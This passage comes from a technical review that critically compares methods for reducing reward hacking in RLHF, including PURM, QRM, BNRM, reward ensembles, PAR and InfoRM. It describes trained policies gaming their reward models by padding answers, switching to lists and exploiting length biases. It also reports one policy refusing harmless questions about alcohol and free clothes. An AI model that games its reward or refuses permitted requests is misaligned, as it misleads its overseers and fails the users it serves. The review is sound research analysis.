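For the April experiments, Sun and colleagues used four public preference datasets: HelpSteer2, the safety-focused PKU-SafeRLHF, conversations from Chatbot Arena, and human comparisons from AlpacaFarm. They split the comparisons in half and trained the reward models under study, all based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on one half. They trained a separate reward model on the other half as the gold evaluator, which had no influence on the policy.

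The policy, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained with PPO on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations on helpfulness and harmlessness. Two reward models scored every response during training, but only one model's scores were used to update the policy. The other's were only reported in the results.

The gold score rose at first in every run. It began to fall around step 1,500 with the scalar model and around step 3,000 with PURM, which reached a higher peak. Sun and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold delay, but their step counts give a factor of two. Their plot ends at about 3,500 steps, soon after PURM's decline begins, so it doesn't show whether PURM's policy would have ended up better than the scalar one.

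They also trained policies on three other reward models. BT-Ensembles combines five scalar models. BRME has several output heads, uses their variance to measure confidence, and tempers the reward with the lowest head's score. RRM is a scalar model with extra training comparisons. The accuracy figures below are plain averages of the four RewardBench categories, so they aren't comparable with the overall scores given earlier.

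| Reward model | Accuracy | Gold score begins to fall |
|---|---|---|
| BRME | 77.1% | around step 1,500 |
| Scalar Bradley-Terry | 78.2% | around step 1,500 |
| RRM | 79.1% | slightly later |
| BT-Ensembles | 80.3% | slightly later |
| PURM | 79.8% | around step 3,000 |

BRME came closest to a null result. It predicts a spread of rewards and uses a pessimistic rule, but its policy deteriorated as early as the one trained on the scalar model. BRME was also the least accurate of the five models, which could fully explain the early deterioration. Except for PURM and the ensemble, whose accuracies are half a point apart, policies trained on less accurate models deteriorated no later than those trained on more accurate ones. Some of the delay seen with other models may therefore come from more accurate mean rewards.

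The ensemble was slightly more accurate than PURM but deteriorated much sooner, so accuracy can't explain PURM's lead. However, Sun and colleagues describe subtracting a penalty for uncertainty only in the PURM run. If the ensemble's policy was trained on the plain average of five scores, it lacked a penalty that could have helped it just as much.

The gold evaluator is also not fully independent of the training reward model, because the two halves of the data share their sources, their annotators and any habits those annotators have. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1, that both reward models make a shared error with a variance of 0.5, and that each adds a private error with a variance of 0.5. If training raises the proxy reward by 4 points by selecting high scores, the gold score will rise by 3 points on average, but true quality will rise by only 2. The gold score excludes gains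 that come from the training reward model's private errors, but it still includes gains from the shared ones. If annotators in both halves liked long answers, for example, the gold score would keep rising as the policy learned to pad its answers.

The fall at step 1,500 is still informative, because shared errors can't cause it. Either the policy was exploiting errors specific to its own reward model, or it had moved to responses that neither the reward model nor the gold evaluator could assess. The gold evaluator never saw such responses in training, so its low scores for them may also be wrong.

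Sun and colleagues plot the proxy reward and the gold score together for PURM, but not for the scalar model. Readers can therefore compare the two policies' gold scores at the same training step, but not how much each policy's gold score rose for a given rise in proxy reward.

### What happens without the penalty

The most direct evidence on whether the distribution matters comes from an ablation in the April version, in which Sun and colleagues repeated the PURM run with three weights on the overlap penalty. A weight of 10 gave the result above. With a weight of 0, PPO received only the mean of each distribution, and the policy did slightly better than the one trained on the scalar model. With a weight of 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

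So learning a distribution helped very little unless the policy update used it. Nearly all of PURM's advantage appeared only with the penalty. The small advantage that remained at a penalty weight of 0 could reflect slightly better mean estimates, or it could be chance, since Sun and colleagues show one curve per setting and don't mention repeated runs.

The overlap values suggest why the weight-0 run was so close to the scalar one. If every response has the same standard deviation and the means follow a normal distribution, the average overlap is

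$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2/2}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the means across responses, divided by the standard deviation of a single response's reward. The average overlaps of 0.04 to 0.14 in PURM's training run put $s$ between about 35 and 10. If the means vary by 5 points, a single reward then has a standard deviation of only 0.14 to 0.5. For two responses whose means differ by 1, spreads of that size change the predicted preference from 0.73 to 0.71 at most. On these assumptions PURM is very nearly a scalar model with a narrow band around each score, and a policy trained on its means should behave much like one trained on scalar scores. The printed training code could explain such narrow spreads, since it pushes every standard deviation down.

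This leaves open how much the learned spread contributes to the penalty. A developer could also compute an overlap from a scalar model by giving every score the same standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, two scores 1 point apart overlap by 0.25, and two scores 3 points apart hardly overlap. A PPO run using the scalar model and this penalty would test whether the learned standard deviations matter. If the scalar policy then lasted until step 3,000, the benefit would have come from penalising responses whose scores resemble recent ones, not from the learned standard deviations.

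The failure at weight 100 is consistent with the size of the penalty. If the overlaps had stayed in the same range, the penalty would have been between 4 and 14 points, about as large as the entire rise in reward during a normal run. A response could then gain more from having an unusual score than from being better. The penalty also started abruptly at step 100, after PPO's critic had learned to predict rewards without it.

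Sun and colleagues present these runs as how they selected the weight, so the PURM curve is the best of three settings, judged by the same gold evaluator that measured the final gain. They don't describe a similar search for the scalar model, where the most obvious setting to tune is the KL penalty $\beta$. Testing three values of $\beta$ would have made the comparison fairer, and a higher value could well have delayed the scalar model's decline until after step 1,500.

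The later version of the paper tests weights of 0, 10 and 50. It also tests penalising the standard deviation directly and drawing the reward at random from the distribution, but keeps the overlap penalty for its main results.

### PURM, judged by GPT-4o-mini

The later version replaces the second reward model with a judge from outside the preference data, GPT-4o-mini, and reports win rates against GPT-4o:

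| | Step | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 14.6% |
| Scalar model, peak | 640 | 49.1% |
| PURM, peak | 960 | 54.7% |

The policy trained on PURM gained 40.1 points, about a sixth more than the 34.5 gained by the policy trained on the scalar model. It also took 1.5 times as long to peak, though Sun and colleagues acknowledge that it too eventually deteriorates.

The change of evaluator answers the main objection to the April experiment. GPT-4o-mini's preferences don't come from the four datasets, so a policy can't score well with it simply by exploiting the habits of their annotators. PURM still does better, so its lead in April is less likely to have been an artefact of the evaluator.

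The size of the lead is harder to trust. Sun and colleagues report no error bars, explaining that repeated runs would take a lot of compute, and they don't give the number of prompts behind each win rate. The 5.6-point difference between the two peaks would have a standard error of about 7 points with 100 prompts and about 3 points with 500. The difference would need roughly 600 prompts to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, or somewhat fewer if the same prompts are hard for both policies. More prompts would not account for the variation between training runs. PPO results can differ noticeably from one random seed to the next, so a second scalar run might have peaked at 46% or at 53%.

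The absolute win rates are also surprising, because even a well-trained model with 3 billion parameters would not be expected to write better answers than GPT-4o more than half the time. HH-RLHF prompts are often simple, which narrows the gap between small and large models. But the policy has probably also learned a style that GPT-4o-mini rates highly, and the judge's instructions not to mark down long responses would encourage that. The comparison between the two policies is still fair if both learned this style equally, but if PURM's policy learned more of it by training productively for longer, some of the 5.6-point difference comes from style.

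The scalar policy's score peaked at step 640 under the AI judge and at around step 1,500 under the second reward model, the evaluator in the April version. If the runs were otherwise alike, this would mean that the second reward model's scores kept rising for hundreds of steps after the AI judge's scores began to fall, as one would expect if it shared the errors of the reward model used in training. However, the two versions may have used different training settings, and a step in one may not equal a step in the other.

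In the April version, Sun and colleagues print responses to test prompts 2 and 60 from the final checkpoints of the scalar and PURM runs. The scalar policy's replies are the refusals described earlier, which treat questions about alcohol and free clothes as misconduct. PURM's replies are plainly better. The alcohol reply gives daily limits for men and women, and the clothes reply mentions thrift shops and apps for free items.

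But the replies are also padded. When asked how to get clothes for free, PURM's policy first discusses the importance of sustainability and ethics, then advises the user to inventory the clothes they own and distinguish needs from wants, and only then turns to where to find free clothes. The alcohol reply lists health risks under a numbered heading before giving any drinking limits, and it attributes those limits to the World Health Organization, which an annotator would have to look up to verify. All four printed replies break off mid-sentence, apparently at a length limit. Two examples are weak evidence, and Sun and colleagues chose them to show PURM's advantage, but they suggest that the penalty prevented one hack, reflexive refusal, and left another, padding, in place. We would expect this if annotators in all the datasets like long, structured answers.

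The final checkpoint is also an odd choice, because PURM's gold score had been falling for about 500 steps by then. The policy that generated these answers had therefore already begun to hack its reward, by Sun and colleagues' own measure.

### QRM with and without risk aversion

Unlike PURM's main comparison, Dorka's experiment isolates the effect of the rule that turns the predicted distribution into a reward. He trained two policies on the same reward model, QRM. One received the mean of QRM's distribution as its reward, and the other received the exponential utility described earlier.

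Both policies started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Dorka first fine-tuned this model for one epoch on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained each policy with RLOO on HH-RLHF prompts. The RLOO training used low-rank adapters, a batch size of 1,024, responses of up to 512 tokens and two responses per prompt, the minimum for RLOO.

The results are curves of QRM's mean and its 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 quantiles for the policy's responses. The risk-averse policy finished higher on all five quantiles, and the two policies' final means were similar. Dorka concludes that risk aversion didn't reduce overall performance and that the risk-averse policy would produce fewer very poor responses.

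If the means are similar and the low quantiles are higher, some of the upper quantiles must be lower. The risk-averse policy therefore moved to responses whose predicted ratings were less spread out but had a similar mean. This shows that the predicted spread isn't determined by the mean alone, and that RLOO can reduce it.

Only QRM scored the responses, so this result doesn't show whether the policy hacked the reward. Dorka trained the risk-averse policy to raise a quantity that depends heavily on QRM's low quantiles, then measured it on those quantiles. A policy could do well on this measure by writing safer answers or by finding a phrasing for which QRM wrongly predicts a narrow range of ratings. Each quantile is a linear function of fixed features, and a policy can exploit errors in the function for the 0.05 quantile just as it can exploit errors in the mean.

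The curves also don't establish the claim about very poor responses. A quantile here describes the range of ratings that QRM predicts for a single response, and the curves appear to average it over many responses. Suppose policy A always writes responses with a low quantile of 0.40, while policy B writes 95 responses with a low quantile of 0.45 and 5 very poor ones with a low quantile of 0. B's average is 0.43, so it looks better than A even though only B writes very poor responses. If $\lambda$ is 5 and we treat these values as certain rewards, the utility that Dorka trained on averages −0.135 for A and −0.150 for B, so it would rank A first. His conclusion is therefore plausible, but counting the responses below some threshold would have tested it directly, ideally with scores from people or an outside judge.

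The experiment also doesn't include a scalar reward model. Dorka uses QRM's mean instead, which is a sensible way to isolate the rule but doesn't separate the effect of the utility function's curvature from the effect of the spread. He plots the results as curves without giving numbers for the final differences, and he doesn't say whether he repeated the runs with other seeds.

### A Bayesian model without a penalty

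*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* introduces the Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM), which converts the language model's features for a response into a list of factors, each of which is zero or positive and has its own probability distribution. Each factor has a weight that is shared across all responses and is also uncertain and non-negative. The reward is the weighted sum of the factors. Training penalizes moving away from prior distributions that favour values near zero, so most factors contribute nothing to a given reward.

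The researchers regard uncertainty about a response's factors as aleatoric and uncertainty about the shared weights as epistemic. In describing the PPO runs, they don't mention lowering the reward for either kind of uncertainty. Sparseness is supposed to protect against reward hacking by leaving the reward model with fewer incidental features that could mislead it.

Two results offer some evidence for this mechanism. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted, an ordinary scalar model's rewards had a correlation of 0.488 with response length, compared with 0.123 for BNRM's. In 761 RewardBench comparisons, about a quarter of the total, BNRM also gave near-zero weight to factors that would have favoured the wrong response. A policy trained on such a reward model should gain less from padding its responses. But the improvement is in the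 reward itself, so the policy would benefit even if the developer discarded every standard deviation.

For the PPO runs, the researchers retrained Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an already strong scalar reward model, as a BNRM. Its RewardBench score rose from 93.1% to 93.6%. They then trained two 8-billion-parameter policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT, for one epoch on 20,000 general instructions, and tested them on eight standard benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge, reading, coding and instruction following.

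They report that the average score rose by 12.15 points for the first policy and 6.57 for the second. These gains don't match the individual results. The printed average for BNRM equals the mean of its eight scores, but the printed averages for the starting models and the other methods are several points lower than the means of theirs. Recalculating all of them gives a different picture:

| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT |
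|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 67.5 | 62.1 |
| PPO with a baseline labelled SK, apparently the scalar Skywork model | 67.5 | 62.8 |
| PPO with the best other baseline | 68.6 | 63.9 |
| PPO with BNRM | 75.0 | 62.3 |

The gain from BNRM was 7.5 points for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. Four of the five baselines did better than BNRM on the second policy. With BNRM, that policy improved by 7.5 points on following instructions but lost 11.8 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion.

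Two tests account for nearly all of the first policy's gain. Its score rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. The average gain on the other six tests was 0.6 points. A model can hardly learn that much trivia from 20,000 general instructions, so the starting model was presumably already producing many of the right answers, but in a form that the scoring program rejected. Learning to answer in the expected form is useful, but it has little to do with whether a policy is exploiting its reward model.

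The researchers also compared the first policy with its starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of prompts designed so that results agree closely with people's votes in Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the trained policy won 50% of the comparisons, lost 22% and tied the rest. Against Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older open model, it won 59% and lost 21%.

Two experts with PhDs then judged 50 of the Arena-Hard pairs without knowing which model had written which response. One preferred the trained policy in 26 pairs and the starting model in 21. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. The other expert preferred the trained policy in 25 pairs and the starting model in 10, a split that would occur only about one time in sixty under the same assumption. Both experts leaned toward the trained policy, as GPT-4.1 did. Their judgements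 are a useful check that the PURM and QRM experiments lack.

These comparisons show that PPO with BNRM improved the policy, but PPO with a good scalar reward model usually does that too. The researchers describe their 50% win rate as far above the "baseline (22% win rate)", but the 22% is how often the starting model beat the trained policy, not the result of training on a different reward model. They had evidently trained policies on several other reward models for the benchmark table, so they could have tested the policy trained on the scalar Skywork model on the same Arena-Hard prompts. The PPO results also describe the policy after a single epoch, with no curve to show whether its quality had peaked or begun to fall.

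### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling makes for a cleaner comparison than PPO because the number of samples fixes the amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of $n$ responses produces a KL divergence from the starting model of at most

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

whatever the reward model. With 10 samples this is 1.4, and with 1,000 it is 5.9. Two reward models that each choose from 1,000 responses have therefore had the same opportunity to find errors, whereas two PPO policies at step 1,000 may have moved very different distances.

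The BNRM paper reports this test on two small Gemma models. The scalar model suffered from reward hacking as the KL divergence grew, while BNRM's choices stayed in line with a gold reward model. Of the BNRM results, this is the most direct evidence on whether a reward model is harder to exploit, because it compares BNRM with a scalar control under equal optimisation. The gold evaluator is again a reward model, so it has the weakness described above if it shares the proxy's biases.

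However, the result doesn't show that uncertainty was responsible. BNRM differs from the scalar model in having non-negative factors, sparse weights and probability distributions, any of which could have helped. Comparing BNRM with a scalar model that has the same sparse, non-negative structure but no distributions would show whether the distributions matter.

Chen and colleagues don't train a policy on OPRM, but they test how well it picks a response from a pool. They wrote a role-playing test of 500 questions, with 5 to 10 responses to each, and labelled the responses good, normal or bad. The score is the share of questions for which the reward model's top choice is a good response. All the reward models use Qwen2.5-7B:

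| Reward model | Role-play training data only | Role-play and general data |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Bradley-Terry | 48.6% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 49.3% | 53.4% |
| OPRM | 49.4% | 54.1% |
| OPRM with quality labels | 50.7% | 55.8% |

With role-play data alone, OPRM beat the plain scalar model by 4 questions out of 500, which is well within chance. With general data added, the difference was 14 or 15 questions. Against a scalar model whose loss includes a margin between the two responses, the difference was 3 or 4. The version with quality labels did best, but it was trained on the same kind of labels that define success on the test.

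The test also optimizes too weakly to reveal hacking. Choosing the best of 10 responses gives a KL of at most 1.4, and reaching a KL of 10 would take about 60,000 responses. Ten responses would rarely include a hack like the rare phrase in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues also score each response by the mean of its nine ratings, so the width of the distribution doesn't affect which response is chosen. Their results add to the evidence that distributional training can improve the mean a little, especially when the data are mixed.

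### The controls each experiment lacks

The policy update used the reward distribution's spread in the PURM and QRM runs, but the researchers don't describe using it in the BNRM or OPRM tests. Evaluators from outside the preference data judged the later PURM runs and the BNRM policy. Among these experiments, only the later PURM comparison deducted reward for uncertainty, used an outside judge, and included a policy trained on a scalar reward model, but Sun and colleagues didn't repeat its runs.

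| Experiment | Gold evaluator | Reported gain | Main missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| PURM with PPO, April 2025 | Reward model trained on the other half of the same data | Decline begins near step 3,000 instead of 1,500, after a higher peak | Scalar model with an overlap penalty from a fixed standard deviation |
| PURM with PPO, later version | GPT-4o-mini, comparing with GPT-4o | Peak win rate of 54.7% instead of 49.1% | Repeated runs with different seeds |
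| QRM with RLOO | None apart from QRM itself | Higher low quantiles at a similar mean | Outside judge, and a policy trained on the utility of the mean |
| BNRM with PPO | GPT-4.1 and two experts, comparing with the starting model | 50% wins and 22% losses with GPT-4.1 | Policy trained on a scalar model, judged on the same prompts |
| BNRM with best-of-n | Another reward model | Stays in line with the gold reward where the scalar model doesn't | Sparse, non-negative scalar model without distributions |
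| OPRM with best-of-n | Quality labels on 500 questions | 54.1% good choices instead of 51.2% | Much larger pools, and a rule that uses the spread |

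## Do ensembles or simpler scalar methods do as well?

Developers can also try to reduce reward hacking with ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score. They can train several and lower the reward for responses on which the scores disagree. Researchers tried this on language models before PURM or QRM existed. Developers can also use one model and limit how much a policy gains by raising its score. A distributional reward model is worth using only if it works better than these methods, or as well with fewer resources.

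### Three rules for an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to turn an ensemble's scores into one reward. If $k$ reward models give a response the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$, with mean $\bar R$, the policy can train on

$$\bar R, \qquad \min_i R_i \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar R - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

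The mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance are all limits or approximations of Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic formula.

Suppose four of five reward models score a padded answer 1 and the fifth scores it 6, while all five score a plain answer 1.5. The padded answer scores higher than the plain one under the mean, 2 compared with 1.5. It scores lower under the minimum, which gives it 1, and under the variance rule with $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives it 0.

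Coste and colleagues simulated human annotators by using a 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, to label the preferred response in every training comparison. The same model served as the gold evaluator. In some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which changed the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family.

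With best-of-n sampling, up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The gold score never declined under the minimum or the variance rule. Under the mean it did decline when the labels were noisy. Coste and colleagues also report how often the gold evaluator scored an ensemble's final response above a single model's, here with noisy labels:

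| Size of each reward model | Optimisation | Mean | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | Best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million | Best-of-n | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million | PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Averaging accounts for most of the gain with best-of-n sampling. With PPO, the variance penalty adds another 7 or 8 points, and without that penalty, averaging the smallest models has almost no effect.

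The PPO runs also suggest that pessimism has an effect beyond that of a KL penalty. With no KL penalty, the minimum and the variance rule reduced the decline in gold score but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.01, stopped the decline. A single reward model needed a $\beta$ of 0.2 to stop it, which considerably lowered the policy's final gold score.

Coste and colleagues also tracked the ensemble's disagreement during training. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores rose about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only about 20% when it trained on the variance rule. So the policy trained on the mean moved towards responses the reward models disagreed on, which is where a pessimistic rule can help.

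But the setup favours ensembles. Since the gold evaluator chose the winners, the labels contained random mistakes but no systematic bias. Reward models trained with different seeds will often make different errors when they fit random mistakes. A bias that real annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, would affect all five models.

The printed examples show another limit. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a major hub. The policies trained on the minimum and the variance rule avoided this repetition, but they put the airport about 43 and 70 miles from the city, when it is actually about 14 miles away.

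### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran a similar test on human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They could then build ensembles of five reward models fine-tuned on the same data, either from one pretrained network or from five different ones. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing helpful conversations, and writing news summaries that stay true to the article.

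On held-out data, the 25 models were about equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Their scores differed much more on responses selected for a high score. For Reddit summaries, best-of-64 sampling with a 3-billion-parameter reward model raised that model's average score from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those fine-tuned from other pretrained networks gave them 2.35. If the last figure is the most accurate, the first model's average was too high by 0.53, and comparing it with models that shared its pretraining would detect less than half of that error. At the two smaller model sizes, the same comparison would detect little more than a quarter.

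Ensembles helped more when their members didn't share a pretrained network. In the same test, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a larger T5 reward model. Averaging five reward models raised this to 87.3% if they shared a pretrained network and to 90.0% if they didn't.

Even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models did not prevent several hacks. After PPO on the ensemble's mean score, about half of the policy's responses were lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the conversation data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied passages twice as long from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual errors easier to avoid. Policies trained on individual ensemble members drifted in the same direction, so averaging the members' scores corrected little.

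Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that ensemble members tend to disagree on close calls near the training data, but can all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from it. Suppose five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra unit of length. An answer that is 10 units longer then gains 8 points under the minimum and 8.6 under the mean minus one standard deviation. Under both rules, the score keeps rising with length. A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length, so with $\lambda$ at 0.5 it would stop the rise, but only at 50 extra units.

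They expect the same weakness in other uncertainty estimates, such as dropout, that don't measure distance from the training data. PURM's standard deviation has this weakness too, and PURM has no second network to compare it with.

The choice of evaluator affected how much hacking was measured. One evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The other was PaLM-2, a general language model that was not trained on that data. With PaLM-2 as the evaluator, the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved away from the starting model.

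### Keeping one score but flattening it

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the scalar reward model alone and change what the policy earns from its scores. They argue that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make PPO's critic hard to train and lead to overly aggressive updates. They also argue that it should rise quickly at first and then level off, because low scores are safer to optimise than high ones. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

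$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

where $r$ is the score of the policy's response and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a response to the same prompt from the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's response. A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores a point higher earns 0.73, and one that scores five points higher earns 0.993. Going from five points to six adds only 0.004.

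Flattening reduces the incentive to hack without identifying the hack. If a good answer scores 2 points above the reference and a padded one scores 8 points above it, PAR gives them 0.88 and nearly 1.00. The padded answer still earns more, but by 0.12 points instead of 6. An uncertainty penalty could reverse the order if the spread were wide enough on the padded answer. PAR also flattens high scores that are deserved.

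Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with PPO on about 33,000 examples. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared each policy with the starting model on a standard set of instructions, adjusting for length:

| Reward used by PPO | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|
| Plain score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
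| Score from five reward models with averaged weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely even though it limits the reward. This may be because the running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the limit. In a second pass through the data, win rates fell for weight averaging and min-max rescaling but stayed high for PAR.

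The plain-score baseline was easy to beat because its KL penalty was very weak, with $\beta$ at 0.005. PAR in effect strengthens that penalty. The slope of its curve never exceeds 0.25, so each extra point of score adds at most 0.25 to the reward, which is like multiplying $\beta$ by at least four. For a response that scores 3 points above the reference, the multiplier is about 22. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues found that raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 on the plain score also improved the win rate, but the table has no row for the plain score with a well-tuned $\beta$.

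On a second dataset, with GPT-5-nano as the judge, the results depended on the policy and the training algorithm. Under PPO, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero with the plain score, while PAR kept training stable. Qwen3-4B did about equally well with or without PAR under PPO, and slightly better without it under GRPO (84% compared with 81%). Llama3.1-8B trained with GRPO ended with a win rate near 62% using PAR and 52% using the plain score, but it reached 74% with direct preference optimisation, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues suggest that PAR helps less under GRPO because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which enlarges the differences that PAR has made smaller.

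### Filtering features and penalising outliers

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* changes both the reward model and the training penalty. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short internal representation before scoring it. Training pushes this representation to keep information that helps predict which response people preferred and to discard other information about the text. If formatting such as bullet points doesn't help predict preferences, the representation should drop it, and the policy then gains no reward from adding bullets. This method can't filter out a feature that annotators did favour, such as length.

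The researchers then noticed that hacked responses, as identified by GPT-4, were outliers in the space of these representations. They measure how far out a response lies with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$(z-m)^{\top} S^{-1} (z-m)$$

where $z$ is the response's representation, and $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the starting model's responses. The distance counts a deviation more heavily in directions in which those responses vary little. During training they subtract a penalty based on this distance from the reward.

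A KL penalty applies to every change in wording, whether or not the change matters. If the starting model writes "for example" and "for instance" equally often, a policy that always writes "for example" adds 0.69 nats of KL each time. The distance penalty would add almost no penalty for that choice, because the two phrases should have almost the same representation.

InfoRM's penalty resembles a distributional method because its formula has the same form as the reward variance from a Bayesian last layer, $h^{\top}H^{-1}h$. The researchers prove that the penalty is equivalent to pessimistic training in InfoRM's representation space. But $S$ describes which responses the starting model usually writes, while $H$ describes which features the training comparisons covered. The reward model can assess a response well even if the starting model rarely writes it.

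They checked the outlier pattern on four language models and 15 datasets. When GPT-4 compared the trained policies with the starting models, policies trained on InfoRM won more often than policies trained on a standard reward model, and adding the distance penalty raised the win rate further. GPT-4 both labeled the hacked responses and judged the policies, so both checks would miss a hack that GPT-4 rates as good.

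### Averaged weights, a stronger KL penalty and early stopping

Weight averaging merges several fine-tuned reward models into one by averaging their parameters. The merged model keeps some of the robustness of an ensemble, but it outputs a single score, so it can't show how much the original models disagree. A stronger KL penalty needs no new model. It improved the win rate for Fu and colleagues, but Coste and colleagues had to raise it so far that final quality suffered.

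Early stopping may be the hardest of these to beat. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the win rate of the best checkpoint. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the choice of checkpoint matters less. A developer who could stop ordinary PPO at its peak would get most of the same quality. In Sun and colleagues' later experiment, PURM was still 5.6 points ahead when both policies were stopped at their peaks.

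Finding the peak requires a gold evaluator or a substitute. With PAR, the training reward levels off at about the time the win rate is high, so the developer can use the reward curve to decide when to stop. The InfoRM researchers propose counting outliers. If the representations follow a normal distribution, 1% of ordinary responses would fall beyond a known distance by chance, so a much larger share is a warning. The warning is less useful if training also penalises the distance, as with PURM's measured uncertainty. Coste and colleagues claim that ensembles remove the need for early stopping, since their policies stayed near their best gold score for 10,000 PPO steps. That result comes from one small policy and the simulated annotators.

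### Knowledge of uncertainty, or smaller rewards?

Penalizing disagreement between reward models can help by steering the policy away from particular responses, or by reducing how much the policy gains from high scores. Best-of-n sampling separates these effects because it depends only on how the responses to a prompt are ranked. Passing every score through PAR's curve doesn't change that ranking, so best-of-n returns the same response. If a pessimistic rule does better than the mean in best-of-n sampling, the improvement must come from the disagreement between the reward models.

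In these comparisons, penalizing disagreement between reward models had little benefit over averaging their scores. In Coste and colleagues' runs, the variance penalty raised the win rate by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with averaging. With Eisenstein and colleagues' largest, separately pretrained models, subtracting the standard deviation from the average lowered the win rate from 90.0% to 89.5% on Reddit summaries and from 81.6% to 79.7% on conversations.

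The evidence from PPO is mixed. The variance penalty's larger gain with PPO, 7 or 8 points, could be due to PPO moving the policy further into responses on which the models disagree, or to a flatter reward. Eisenstein and colleagues report PPO results for the ensemble mean and for the mean minus the standard deviation at the same $\beta$, across two tasks and three model sizes. With separately pretrained ensembles, the mean scored higher in 21 of 34 settings and the mean minus the standard deviation in 11, with two ties. But policies trained at the same $\beta$ can end up at different distances from the starting model, and this comparison doesn't control for that.

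Coste and colleagues and Eisenstein and colleagues both plot gold scores against KL divergence, so readers can compare single models with ensembles at equal KL divergence. Neither group tests a bounded scalar reward. Fu and colleagues test several bounded rewards, but they don't test a penalty for ensemble disagreement, and they plot win rates against the number of training examples. We therefore can't tell from these three studies whether such a penalty would beat a bounded reward at equal KL divergence.

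### What each method costs

Training an ensemble of five reward models takes five fine-tuning runs, and each of the policy's responses then needs five scores. If each model has 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, the weights take up 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 16 for a single model. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four members and five, so a developer could use four and reduce all three by a fifth. Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles more useful when the members were pretrained separately, but this takes far more compute, and most developers can't do it at current model sizes.

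| Method | Extra training | Extra work to score a response |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | Four more reward models | Four more passes |
| Weight averaging of five | Four more reward models | None |
| Gaussian head, as in PURM | One more output | Almost none |
| Bayesian last layer | One matrix, calculated from the comparisons | One matrix multiplication |
| PAR | None | One reference response per prompt, written and scored once |

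PURM's extra output adds about 4,000 weights to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A Gaussian head adds so little to the model's size that even a small benefit would justify it.

An ensemble can use less compute if its members share most of their network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares three separate reward models with one model that has three output layers, using PPO on a 1.3-billion-parameter policy. The two reached similar gold scores, and the shared model needed only one pass through its training data, while each separate model had three. If Eisenstein and colleagues are right, though, outputs that share most of a network should also share more of its errors.

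A developer with room for five reward models could also use the memory for one larger model. Eisenstein and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison, with best-of-64 sampling for summaries and best-of-32 for conversations. All the ensembles here average separately pretrained models:

| Reward model | Total parameters | Reddit summaries | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
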